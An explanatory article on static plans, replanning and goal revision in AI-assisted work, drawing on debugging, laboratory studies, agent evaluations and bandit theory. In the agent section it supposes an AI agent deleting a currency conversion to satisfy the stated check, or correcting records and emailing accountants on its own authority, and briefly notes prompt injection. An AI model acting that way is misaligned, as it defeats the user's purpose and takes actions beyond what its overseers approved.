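# Static task plans and adaptive replanning when results change the goal

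## What are static plans, replanning and a change of goal?

Planning means working out a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A person or a program can plan many tasks completely before acting, such as a payroll run that is much the same every month. In other tasks, such as hunting an unfamiliar bug or running experiments on a material nobody has measured, people learn from each result what to try next, and occasionally learn that the original goal was mistaken. People who use AI for such work can set the whole plan at the start. They can also read each result themselves, decide what comes next and give a language model one small job at a time. Or they can hand the task to an AI system that reads the results and chooses its own next steps.

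Suppose a company's monthly sales report shows wrong totals, and a manager asks only for the calculation to be repaired. The company has paper invoices for a test month in which every sale was in euros, and an older version of the reporting code still gives the right total for that month. Programmers have made 1,024 changes to the code since that version, and the total went wrong after one of them.

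The usual way to find the change that made the total wrong is binary search, which Git, a program for recording changes to code, provides through its bisect command. The tester tries the version in the middle of the range. If that version gives the right total, the faulty change is in the later half; otherwise, it is in the earlier half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so ten tests reduce 1,024 to one ($1024/2^{10} = 1$), provided that a single change caused the fault and every later version shows it.

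The search ends at a change in how the report handles currency. The older code treated every amount as euros, while the newer code reads the currency stored with each sale and converts dollars. A comparison with the invoices shows that the newer code is correct, because the company now also sells in dollars, but that a faulty import labelled euro sales as dollar sales in the stored records. The task is now to correct those records and decide whom to tell, rather than to repair the calculation.

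### Fixed plans, branches and replanning

A *static plan* is a list of steps that its author fixes before anyone carries out the first of them. For the sales report it might run:

1. Find the change after which the total went wrong.
2. Correct the calculation in that change.
3. Run the report on the test month and compare the total with the invoices.
4. Publish the corrected report.

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) calls this arrangement open-loop. The paper presents a system in which a language model writes and revises plans for simulated household and computer tasks. Its notation for open-loop planning is $\rho(P_0 \mid g, o_1)$, where a planning rule $\rho$ produces the entire plan $P_0$ from the goal $g$ and the first observation $o_1$, without using any later observations.

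Whether a plan counts as static depends on the level of detail. The list of four steps above is static, but nobody could have listed the ten tests within step 1 beforehand, because the second test falls on version 256 or version 768 depending on the outcome of the first. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the same mixture in systems built on language models, with a high-level plan and a step-by-step agent that works out how to carry out each item.

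A *branching plan* is also complete in advance, but it contains an instruction for each result that its author foresaw. The halving search is a very pure example. Its tree has one possible first test, two possible second tests, four third tests and so on up to 512 tenth tests. That makes 1,023 tests in all, of which any single run uses ten. Nobody writes the tree down, because a short rule generates it. In *Fighting regressions with git bisect*, Couder (2009) explains how a script can do the testing. The script returns 0 for a good version, 125 for a version that cannot be tested, perhaps because it does not compile, and any other number from 1 to 127 for a bad one. Numbers from 128 to 255 stop the search, and Couder suggests 255 for "some very abnormal situation". The designers foresaw three kinds of answer and made the search stop for anything else. Someone who had seen mislabelled records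 before could also have added a branch to the four-step plan, with an instruction to inspect the data if the change turned out to be correct, but the manager's team had not seen such records before.

The number of steps taken between looks at the results also matters. A *round* is a batch of steps chosen together before any of their results are seen, so no step can respond to the result of another in the same round. Halving takes ten rounds of one test each. With enough machines, the company could instead test every 32nd version at once, which takes 31 tests and leaves 32 candidates, and finish with a second round of 31 tests.

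*Replanning* means rewriting the remaining steps based on the results so far, while keeping the same goal. For example, if the invoices for the test month turn out to be in a warehouse that is closed for a week, the team replaces step 3 with a comparison against bank statements and carries on repairing the calculation.

The event that causes replanning is the *trigger*, and designers differ over what should count as one. In lecture slides, Lascarides distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether all the remaining steps are. In the closed warehouse example, the tests in step 1 can still go ahead, so action monitoring finds no problem until the team reaches step 3, whereas plan monitoring finds it as soon as the team learns of the closure.

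*Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), a standard textbook, gives separate procedures for replanning before every action, replanning only when necessary, and replanning while acting continues. It also describes a more modest method, in which a monitor works backwards from the goal to compute, for each action, the conditions under which the rest of the plan would still succeed. The monitor then performs the latest action in the plan whose conditions currently hold. A service robot with a plan to open a door and clear a table will skip opening the door if it is already open, and will repeat a pick-up if its gripper turns out to be empty. The robot adapts to what it observes without changing the plan. The plan fails only when the current state meets none of the computed conditions.

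Replanning on a trigger can miss a wrong repair, as the sales report shows. The system that Sun and colleagues built runs a check at the end of each sub-goal and revises the plan only if the check fails, which saves model calls. Comparable checks for the four-step plan would be that the search has found a change, that the report runs, and that the total matches the invoices. A wrong repair can pass all three, in which case the plan is not revised. A planner that reconsiders the remaining steps after every result would at least reconsider them once the search had ended, but it would also deliberate again on the many occasions when nothing needed to change.

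### What a result can change

Results differ in how much they change, and the smallest change is to a *detail of the next step*. For example, if the search ends at change number 617, that number fills a blank in step 2. Sun and colleagues call observations of this sort, which agree with what the planner predicted, in-plan feedback. In their example, the task is to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The system receives a sentence listing a knife, a lettuce, a salt shaker and a soap bottle on a counter. A model call picks out the lettuce's label, and the later actions use that label without any change to the plan.

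A result may instead require a change in the *order or choice of steps*. In the lettuce task, the attempt to clean the lettuce fails because the agent is not standing at a sink. That observation contradicts the prediction, so the model adds a trip to the sink to the plan, and the system resumes from the third step. The formula for this is $\rho(P_t \mid g, c_t, P_{t-1})$, where $c_t$ is the history of actions and observations up to step $t$ and $P_{t-1}$ is the previous plan. In the sales case, the note attached to change 617 shows that a programmer introduced the conversion on purpose. It then makes sense to compare some records with invoices before changing the code. The goal, for now, is still to repair the calculation.

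In the two formulas, the plan has a subscript that changes from 0 to $t$, but the goal $g$ has no subscript. Every revision this system makes still serves the goal it was given at the start. When the comparison shows that the code is right and the records are wrong, $g$ itself no longer fits. *Goal revision* means changing what the task is meant to achieve because of a result.

Revising a goal does more than add steps to a plan. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion of completion. By that definition, a revised goal creates a new task, and the old criterion no longer applies. Here the old criterion was that the total for the test month should match the invoices. A programmer can meet it in a minute by deleting the currency conversion, but the report will then be wrong for every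 genuine dollar sale, and any other program that reads the false records will still read them. The new task requires comparing the records with the invoices one by one. It also requires deciding whom to tell, and it is hard to imagine an automatic check for that decision.

In automated planning, goal reasoning means that a system keeps checking whether its goals remain feasible and relevant to its longer-term mission. Ghallab and colleagues place it at the highest level of monitoring and list only a few experiments. On the spacecraft DS1, a component called the Mission Manager reviewed the mission's progress, selected goals for the next one or two weeks and passed them to the planner with constraints such as the energy that had to remain in the batteries. The system ARTUE detects a discrepancy while carrying out a plan, builds an explanation for it and may then produce a new goal.

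The distinction between replanning and goal revision is not firm, because it depends on how the goal is worded. If the manager had asked for "sales figures we can trust", correcting the records would count as replanning, and only deciding whom to tell would fall outside the original request. It seems best to keep to the wording of the person who set the task. Otherwise, the goal could be read so broadly that every change of aim would count as a change of method, and nobody would have to consult the manager.

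### The sales report in three pairs of hands

Under the static plan, an AI system finds change 617 and proceeds to step 2, correcting the calculation. It removes the conversion, the total for the test month matches, and the report goes out. Each step has succeeded by its own criteria. The system may well have noted that the conversion looked deliberate, but the plan has no step for acting on that observation.

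Either a person or a model can write a static plan. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of dividing a task into parts, one of which is a static plan written by people. Human designers supply every subtask, as in the traditional software sequence of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. The model then has no planning to do, its behaviour varies less, and the designers can insert checks for mistakes that models are known to make. However, the designers cannot fit the subtasks to the particular case.

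A person who replans instead runs the search, then gives the model change 617 and asks how it affects the totals. This is a *bounded call*: a short model call with a stated task, in which the model can't choose the next call. She expected an arithmetic slip, but the answer describes a deliberate conversion. In her next call, she therefore supplies forty records with their invoices and asks for every currency mismatch. The resulting list shows euro sales stored as dollars. She takes it to the manager, they agree that the records are now the problem, and she divides the work again into three calls: one to write a query that counts the affected records, one to draft a correction script without running it, and one to draft a message to the accountants. This new division is *re-decomposition*. It differs from the designers' list in the survey by Yang and colleagues because she makes it after seeing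 a result, as often as results require.

A person can watch every step of a task without choosing the steps. Couder explains that a user can run the halving search by hand, testing each version and reporting it good or bad, or can leave the testing to a script. In both cases, the program ordinarily picks the next version. A user who tests by hand sees every result but makes almost none of the decisions, and somebody who approves an AI system's proposals one after another can end up in much the same position.

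An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own next steps in a loop. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes a thought about what to do, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and repeats. Del Rosario and colleagues contrast this design with planning first. Given the manager's request, an agent could run the search, read change 617, query the records and find the mislabelled sales without human help. It might take the same steps as the person did, in the same order. It could then stop and report what it found, or remove the conversion because the request was to repair the calculation. It could also correct the records and write to the accountants, but it would then have revised the goal on its own authority. A designer can let an agent replan but not revise the goal, for instance by making it wait for approval before it writes to the company's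 database. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this safeguard for critical or irreversible actions.

### Why keep the plan with a person?

When a person holds the plan, that person sees each step before the next one begins and keeps control of the goal. Del Rosario and colleagues partly support this arrangement. They praise a plan written in advance as predictable and auditable, since a human expert can inspect it before anything happens. They add that an attacker's instruction hidden in a web page cannot add actions to a plan that was complete before the system read the page. In their design, though, a model writes the plan and human inspection is optional, so a person who holds the plan and rewrites it after each result goes well beyond their proposal. Others doubt that such an arrangement can compete. Chen and colleagues report that as tasks have become longer and more open-ended, research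 has moved from planning first towards systems that plan a step, observe and plan again, or that search among alternatives. This counts against static plans more than against people, since a person using bounded calls also plans again after each observation. People may be slower, though, because an agent can take its next step as soon as a result arrives, while a person has to read and understand the result first, and somebody has to pay for that time.

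## How often do results change the next step?

A person who replans after each result is slower than an agent, but that matters only if results often require a decision. How often they do can be measured in three ways. The *surprise rate* is the share of results that differ from what the person or program predicted. The *replanning rate* is the share after which somebody rewrites the remaining steps, and the *goal-revision rate* is the share after which the task itself changes.

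In the sales report, the person who re-planned got twelve results: ten tests, the answer about change 617, and the list of currency mismatches. None of the ten tests surprised her, and under the halving rule she had nothing to rewrite after them. The answer about change 617 surprised her, and she rewrote her next call. The list of currency mismatches changed the goal, although she had half expected to find some when she asked for it. Her surprise rate was therefore 1 in 12, her replanning rate 2 in 12, and her goal-revision rate 1 in 12.

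### Surprises in working laboratories

Much of the evidence on surprise comes from one psychologist, Kevin Dunbar, whose *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four molecular biology laboratories at an American university. Before a laboratory's weekly meeting, he asked the scientist due to present what the data meant and what the next step would be. He then recorded the meeting and interviewed the scientist again afterwards. He relied on the recordings because scientists' memories were poor. One scientist made a discovery during a meeting, but when Dunbar asked him four times over nine months how it had come about, he never recalled that his colleagues had reasoned it out with him.

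In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues counted the results that scientists reported at twelve such meetings, four in each of three laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions.

When a result matched the prediction, the scientists typically went on to the next experiment in their planned sequence. When results were unexpected, they usually blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They did so for 196 of the 223 unexpected results and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the 223 with the same method, a modified one or similar control conditions. The unexpected result recurred in 84 cases, and the scientists now explained 51 of these by theory and 33 by method.

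The paper gives no replanning rate, but these counts allow a rough estimate. If every follow-up was an addition to the plan, 154 of 417 results (37%) changed the next step. The true rate could be lower if the scientists had already scheduled some of the follow-ups. It could be higher if they abandoned a line of work after any of the other 69 surprises, since that would also be a change of plan and the count leaves it out. Results that led to a theoretical explanation, either immediately or after a repeat, make up 12% to 19% of the total, depending on how much the groups of 27 and 51 overlap.

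Nobody counted how often goals changed. One of the laboratories, for example, was trying to find out how HIV enters its host, and it would still have that goal even if it adopted a new theory of how the virus does so.

The scientists had some reason to blame the method nine times out of ten. In interviews, they explained that errors of method are common, and the follow-ups partly support this, since 70 of the 154 did not reproduce the surprising result. A laboratory that revised its theory after every surprising result would have made many unnecessary revisions.

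People with no laboratory experience also revise their beliefs only gradually when data conflict with a theory. In the same paper, 32 volunteers read a theory about whether a red pill could improve mood and then saw the outcomes of 40 patients one at a time. On a five-point scale, their belief in the pill was 2.03 points higher after strong data than after weak data when the theory made an effect plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when the theory made it implausible. The theory's influence on how they read the data was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients, but not after 40.

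Dunbar's own chapter has a separate count from four meetings of a single large laboratory. Judging by their size and subjects, the three laboratories in the 2004 paper were the other three he visited, so the two counts probably don't overlap. Of the 70 experimental conditions the large laboratory reported, 22 came out as expected, 18 did not, and 30 were run without a prediction, to see what would happen. Surprises were therefore 26% of all conditions, or 45% of those with a prediction. The 30 conditions without a prediction don't count as surprises, but they matter at least as much for planning, because it's hard to see how anyone could have fixed the step after them in advance.

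In this laboratory, 12 of the 18 surprises led to new hypotheses and Dunbar found little attempt to explain them away, whereas scientists in the other three laboratories attributed 88% of theirs to method. But he had picked this laboratory because it produced many expected and unexpected findings, and a "new hypothesis" is a looser category than a theoretical explanation, so the 2004 figures seem the safer guide. He also found that scientists ignored surprises that came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment to work. They attended to early surprises that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and to all late ones.

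One unexpected result at that laboratory changed the theory and the next steps but not the goal, which was to explain how certain immune cells cause an autoimmune disease. A researcher expected two kinds of these cells to travel to different organs, one to the heart and the other to the joints, but found both kinds in both places. The group had assumed that a single mechanism let a cell into an organ and started the disease there. By the end of the meeting, they had replaced it with two mechanisms, and colleagues were proposing new experiments.

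Surprises are common outside biology too. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, recorded two astronomers examining images of a galaxy for 53 minutes and a physicist checking a computer model for 15. The astronomers remarked on 27 features, of which 9 were anomalous. The physicist remarked on 9, of which 4 were anomalous, although he had believed beforehand that his model was correct. Each session therefore averaged one anomaly every four to six minutes. The astronomers returned to an anomaly more than four times as often as to an expected feature within the same stretch of work. These figures come from only two sessions and don't show how often the scientists then did something they had not planned.

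### Working out an unknown key

How often laboratory results surprise scientists depends on how well they know their material and how reliable their methods are. Psychologists can remove much of that variation by giving everyone the same thing to discover. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) taught 20 adults to use a programmable toy called BigTrak and then asked them to discover what its repeat key did.

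Suppose a participant believes that "repeat 3" runs the whole program three times. She enters five moves, adds "repeat 3" and watches the toy carry out the five moves and then repeat only the last three. She now has to choose another rule to believe and another program to try. Klahr and Dunbar describe discovery as a search through two spaces at once. The hypothesis space contains every rule the key might follow, and the experiment space contains every program she might enter. She uses her current rule to choose an informative program, and the outcome eliminates some rules and may suggest others.

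Some participants found new hypotheses by searching their memory and others by generalising from results. In a second study, participants had to think of possible rules before experimenting. Those who failed to think of the correct rule at that stage later found it only by generalising from experiments. This is a serious difficulty for branching plans, because these participants could not have written a branch for the correct rule when it had not occurred to them.

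*A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two spaces, one of ways to represent the data and one of types of experiment. None of the four is a space of goals. The experimenters set the goal, which was to find out what the key does, so nobody could have used this task to measure how often people revise their goals.

A later experiment by Dunbar comes closer. According to a summary by the website Global Cognition, students had to discover what controlled the behaviour of certain genes, and the results contradicted their original hypothesis. Some students kept looking for evidence to support it, and none of them found the mechanism. Others made it their new goal to explain the puzzling results, and they tended to succeed. The students chose how to respond, so those who changed their goal may simply have been better reasoners. They also changed only a sub-goal, since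 their overall task was still to explain the genes' behaviour.

### Hypotheses in debugging

The computer scientist Andreas Zeller teaches debugging as a similar loop. The programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause and tests a prediction based on it. The programmer then refines the hypothesis and tests something narrower if the prediction holds, or finds a different hypothesis if it fails. The loop ends when the hypothesis explains the failure and predicts what will fix it.

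In the sales report, one hypothesis is that the conversion code is faulty, which predicts that it will turn a genuine dollar sale into the wrong number of euros. The programmer works out one such sale by hand, gets the same figure as the code, and drops the hypothesis. The next hypothesis, that the stored records are wrong, predicts that some invoices in euros will have records in dollars, and a comparison of forty records confirms this. Confirming the second hypothesis ended the task as the manager had set it, so a count of abandoned hypotheses would not include the change of goal.

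The biologists' rate may not apply to debugging. A programmer can often repeat a test in seconds under identical conditions, so a failed prediction is less likely to come from a faulty method and more likely to count against the hypothesis straight away. But a programmer who can test quickly has less reason to think hard before each guess, and may be wrong more often.

### What AI agents do with bad results

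An agent reads every result but may not change its next step in response. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted samples of failed runs by cause in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR. With a version of GPT-4 from 2023, 12 of 31 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed. With o1, a later model from the same company, 2 of 32 did. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task midway, often by submitting an answer before looking at all the relevant material. The samples contain only failed runs, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents replan, but they do show that agents had become much less likely to ignore an error message.

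The agents still changed course late and only slightly. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, the instructions mentioned a documentation file, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. When a file's text encoding was unknown, they tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. Errors did prompt these agents to change their next step, but they tended to adjust a detail when a different method would have worked better.

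Kwa and colleagues also asked whether agents do worse on tasks that resemble untidy real work. They listed 16 "messiness" factors and gave each task one point for every factor present. Several factors describe work in which results are likely to matter:

- the agent has to gather information it could not know beforehand, for instance by probing a new system;
- the task provides no way to check an answer along the way;
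- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
- the agent could meet the stated conditions and still defeat the purpose, as a programmer would by deleting the currency conversion.

Other factors, such as competition against an adversary, have less to do with replanning, so the score is a rough proxy for how often results change a plan, not a rate.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among software tasks that take a person the same time, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Agents would therefore succeed, on average, about 40 percentage points less often on a task scoring 7 than on an equally long task scoring 2. Messiness explained roughly a quarter of the variation in success that task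 length did not. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half, so progress on messy work had not stalled.

The 8.1 figure has limitations. The researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the slope. They warn that it may fit much later models less well, and the models they tested were all out by spring 2025. Extending the line to research projects would also be unsafe, because no task in the set was that messy.

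Two of the hardest tasks for their length resemble the BigTrak experiment. In both, the agent has to guess a hidden function and has reason to use few probes. Making a task harder for people does not always make it harder for agents. One task involved finding a fact in the "AR report" among many files. The researchers replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the actual name was "ARA report", and guessed. It should have looked more widely after the empty search, and it did look more widely more often when it had no name to search for.

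### Routine work

In mature routine work, the procedure already covers most results, because people have added branches for past surprises. A payroll office, for example, has run the same steps every month for years. The first time an employee had two bank accounts, someone had to work out what to do, and the procedure now includes that case.

If each result forces a rewrite with probability $p$, independently of the others, an $n$-step plan stays unchanged with probability $(1-p)^n$. At the biologists' rough rate of 37%, a ten-step plan would stay unchanged about once in a hundred times ($0.63^{10} \approx 0.01$). If payroll needed a rewrite after one result in a thousand (an invented figure), the same plan would stay unchanged 99 times in a hundred. Real results are not independent, because one bad batch of records can spoil several steps in a row, but correcting for that would still leave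 a large difference.

A rare exception can still be expensive. If the month's total is ten times the usual figure, the payroll office should not send the payments, even though every step ran correctly. The office can cover that case with one check on the total and an instruction to call a person.

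## How much can reacting to results gain in theory?

The payroll office can cover its rare exceptions with a few branches, but the number of branches grows quickly when every step can turn out in several ways. If each of $d$ steps has $b$ possible results, a branching plan has $b^d$ paths from start to finish. The search through 1,024 code changes has ten tests with two results each, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, one for each change that might be at fault. Git also allows a third result, for versions that can't be tested, which raises the number of paths for ten steps to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. The full written plan would contain $1 + 3 + 9 + \dots + 3^9 = 29{,}524$ steps.

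Real plans can be smaller than this, because different results often lead to the same next step, so branches rejoin. Sometimes a short rule, such as the halving rule, also generates the whole tree. Where neither is true, replanning avoids most of the planning, because a single run follows only one path. A person who decides each step after seeing the previous result makes ten decisions instead of 29,524, but she has to read every result before the work can continue.

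### Searching in rounds

She can look at the results less often if she runs several tests in each round. In a round, $k$ tests at evenly spaced versions of the code split the range into $k+1$ parts, and the fault lies in the part between the last pass and the first failure. With $r$ rounds she can search $(k+1)^r$ candidates. To search $n$ candidates she needs $k = n^{1/r} - 1$ tests in each round, or $r(n^{1/r} - 1)$ in total.

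The table below shows the totals for 1,024 changes, with the figures for three and four rounds rounded up to whole tests. The last column adds an invented penalty of ten tests per round.

| Rounds | Tests in total | Cost if a round costs as much as ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,033 |
| 2 | 62 | 82 |
| 3 | 28 | 58 |
| 4 | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 |

Going from one round to ten saves 1,013 tests. The second round alone provides 95% of that saving, and the last five together save only five tests. She would still use all ten rounds if only the number of tests mattered, but each round also causes a delay, because work stops while she reads the results and decides what to do next. With the invented penalty for each round, three rounds give the lowest total, and ten give nearly twice that total. The true penalty depends on how many minutes she needs per round.

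The table counts every round the same, however many results it contains. That is reasonable for passes and failures, since a program can find the boundary between them. It is less reasonable for laboratory results that somebody has to interpret one by one. Reading 31 of those takes much longer than reading one, so large rounds lose some of their advantage.

### Choosing among uncertain options in batches

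The tests in the search are also perfectly reliable. Experiments often aren't, and a planner then has to decide how long to keep trying an option that looks poor. The standard model of this decision is the *multi-armed bandit*. Suppose a doctor has $K$ drugs with unknown success rates and $T$ patients to treat. She can learn which drugs are poor only by giving them to some of the patients. Her *regret* is how many fewer successes she can expect than if she gave everyone the best drug. In a *batched* bandit, she treats a batch of patients at the same time and sees their results only when the whole batch has finished, so each batch is a round.

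Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analysed a simple method for this situation. In every batch but the last, the doctor gives each remaining drug to the same number of patients, and afterwards she drops any drug whose average is clearly below the best. In the last batch everyone gets the drug with the best average so far. With $M$ batches, the worst-case regret, which is the regret under the least favourable success rates, grows in proportion to

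$$\sqrt{K}\; T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For a million patients, the part of this expression that depends on $T$ is 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and about 1,250 with five. A doctor who saw every result before treating the next patient would get it down to 1,000. These numbers leave out constants, so only their ratios mean anything, but they fall in the same way as the test counts in the search, with most of the gain in the first few rounds.

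In general, near-optimal worst-case regret requires on the order of $\log \log T$ batches, and Gao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on that order. With base-2 logarithms, $\log \log T$ grows only from about 4.3 for a million patients to 5.3 for a trillion.

The batches should differ in size. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the options are points on an unknown smooth curve, such as the settings of a machine. It describes an earlier schedule that needs at most $\lceil \log_2 \log_2 T \rceil + 1$ batches for $T$ trials. With a million trials, the schedule uses five batches, and the planner looks at the results after about 1,000, 33,000, 210,000 and 632,000 trials, and again at the end. The first look comes after a thousandth of the trials, when the planner knows least and a wrong choice would waste the most.

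Worst-case regret is an easier standard to meet because it compares methods on problems that are hard for all of them. If one drug is far better than the rest, a doctor who sees every result can drop the others early, and her regret grows only with $\log T$. Matching her regret on such easy problems takes more batches than matching it in the worst case. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, showed that on the order of $\log T$ batches are enough, and Gao and colleagues had shown that at least on the order of $\log T / \log \log T$ are necessary. With $B$ batches, Esfandiari and colleagues' bound contains the factor $T^{1/B}$, which for a million trials is about 16 with five batches, 4 with ten and 2 with twenty. The same root appears in the search formula, where each round divides the number of candidates by $n^{1/r}$.

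Choosing when to end each batch based on the results hardly helps in the worst case, according to both Gao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. It does help on some easier problems, where Esfandiari and colleagues used it to improve the earlier guarantee by a factor of up to $K$. A planner who mainly wants protection against the worst case could therefore fix the times for checking results before the work starts.

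A trigger can still save a lot of rewriting. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (Xiong, Wang and Yang, 2023) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program makes $N$ attempts at a task and improves its policy, or rule for choosing actions, as it goes. If the program keeps the same policy throughout each of $B$ equal batches, its regret is on the order of $\sqrt{N} + N/B$, so it needs about $\sqrt{N}$ batches, or 1,000 for a million attempts, to keep the second term from dominating. If it instead changes its policy only when the new data would improve its estimates by more than a set threshold, the number of changes is on the order of $\log N$, or about 14 for a million attempts, before multiplying by constants that depend on the task. However, the program has to check the data after every attempt to see whether it has reached the threshold.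 A person who copied this method would rarely rewrite her plan but would still have to read every result, unless a program did the checking for her.

All these savings require the options' payoffs to remain stable. Esfandiari and colleagues also analysed bandits whose payoffs can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. Regret over $T$ trials in $B$ batches is then at least on the order of $T/B$, and a planner with ten options and a million trials needs about 300 batches, compared with about five when payoffs are stable. A planner who looks at results only a few times may be acting on outdated information.

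### When a fixed order does almost as well

How much does a planner lose by never looking at all? Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed a measure of this loss called the *adaptivity gap*:

$$\sup_I \frac{\text{ADAPT}(I)}{\text{NONADAPT}(I)}$$

Here $I$ is an instance of a problem, $\text{ADAPT}(I)$ is the expected value of the best policy that can react to results, and $\text{NONADAPT}(I)$ is that of the best fixed plan. The gap is the largest value that the ratio $\text{ADAPT}(I)/\text{NONADAPT}(I)$ can take, or approach, over all instances.

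They applied the measure to filling a knapsack with items of uncertain size, which is the same problem as fitting jobs of uncertain length into a limited time. One of their examples, rescaled to a ten-hour day, has three jobs of equal value. Job A takes 2 or 6 hours with equal probability, job B always takes 8, and job C takes 4 or 9 with equal probability. A job that runs past the end of the day earns nothing.

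The best fixed order is A, B, C. If A takes 2 hours, B just fits and the planner finishes two jobs. If A takes 6 hours, B overruns and the planner finishes one, so the average is 1.5 jobs. A planner who checks the time after A can start C instead of B when only 4 hours remain, and C has an even chance of finishing in time. This raises the average to 1.75 jobs, one sixth more than with the fixed order.

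Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds four in this problem, however many jobs there are and whatever the probabilities of their lengths. They also found a case in which it comes arbitrarily close to 1.25. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, have since raised that lower figure to about 1.37, so the gap lies somewhere between 1.37 and 4. Against this loss, a fixed order has the advantage of being short. Dean and colleagues describe a case in which the best policy's decision tree has at least $\binom{n}{n/2}$ end points for $n$ jobs, which is 184,756 for twenty jobs. (As with halving, a short rule generates this tree. The planner picks one type of job when an odd number of hours remains and another type when the number is even.)

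Barak and Talgam-Cohen also consider a harsher version, in which an overrun forfeits everything earned so far. Their example is a drone that loses all its samples if its battery runs out before it returns. The gap is larger here, between 2 and 8.47. They prove that a single look at the remaining capacity can raise the expected value by up to 69% over the best plan with no looks ($1 + \ln 2 \approx 1.69$), and that this maximum is exact. In some cases, a planner who looks every time still earns at least 1.18 times as much as one who looks once.

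They give repeated prompts to a language model as one reason to limit how often results are checked, since each prompt takes time and money, and they remark that the added benefit of further prompts is often small. Their theorems are about knapsack problems and don't establish that remark. The bound of four may not apply to debugging and research either, because it depends on several features of the knapsack problem that they often lack.

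The most important of these features is independence. In the knapsack problem, knowing the length of one job doesn't help predict the length of another, so the only useful information in a result is how much time remains. In the search for the faulty change, one test can rule out half of the remaining candidates. The best fixed plan needs 1,023 tests while the best adaptive plan needs ten, and this ratio grows with the number of changes. Results in debugging and research are usually informative in this way, so reacting to them can improve on a fixed plan by far more than a factor of four.

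The bound also assumes that nobody can stop a job once it has started. Dean and colleagues give an example with twenty jobs, each equally likely to finish instantly or to take slightly longer than the whole day. Without cancellation, the planner can expect to complete about one job ($\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18$ and so on), because the first long job uses up the day. If she can cancel any job that doesn't finish instantly, she can expect to complete ten. Programmers can often stop a test that has clearly gone wrong, and in those cases most of the benefit of reacting to results may come from abandoning steps early rather than from choosing their order.

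The gap can widen further when each step uses several scarce resources. A Microsoft-hosted abstract for a talk on joint work with Dean and Goemans gives a packing problem with $d$ constraints in which the gap can reach the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Some tasks have no sensible fixed plan to compare with because a plan made in advance might not be feasible, and Dean and colleagues exclude these tasks from the measure. Repairing an unknown fault is arguably one of them, since nobody can plan the repair before knowing what is broken.

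### When replanning comes too late

The planners in these results react in the best possible way, which includes weighing every possible outcome before acting and often takes too much computation. A method that needs less computation is to assume that everything will go well, make one plan, and make another when something goes wrong.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that takes a problem in which actions have several possible outcomes, each with a probability, and removes the probabilities. An early version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned every outcome into a separate action, as though the planner could choose what would happen. In both versions, an ordinary planner called FF finds a plan for the simplified problem. The program follows that plan until it reaches a state the plan did not predict, then plans again from that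 state.

FF-Replan won the International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, although most of its rivals reasoned about probabilities and it did not. Nobody entered it in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on that year's problems, and it reached the goal more often than the official winner in eight of the nine groups. They credit its speed, which let it plan for problems too large for its rivals, but they also note that most of the competition problems were forgiving. In one group, a robot hand sometimes drops a block on the table, and the program can plan to pick it up again. Even so, it could be wasteful on the 2006 block problems, where its successful runs averaged about 73 actions, while another program averaged 37 and succeeded every time.

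Two of the 2004 problems show what happens when a mistake is permanent. In both, a car can take either of two routes, and only one has spare tyres. In one version the driver can phone for a spare at a cost, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all 30 trials. In the other version a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant succeeded in all 30. Nothing in FF-Replan's simplified problem favoured the route with spares, because a plan could always assume that no tyre would go flat.

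Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, objected that such competitions used problems on which replanning could hardly fail, and defined when a problem is "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post, summarises their conditions. The problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which path it takes. The problem must also have a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, and the planner must be able to make reaching it less likely by choosing one action over another when both might still succeed. A planner that discards the probabilities loses information it needs for such problems.

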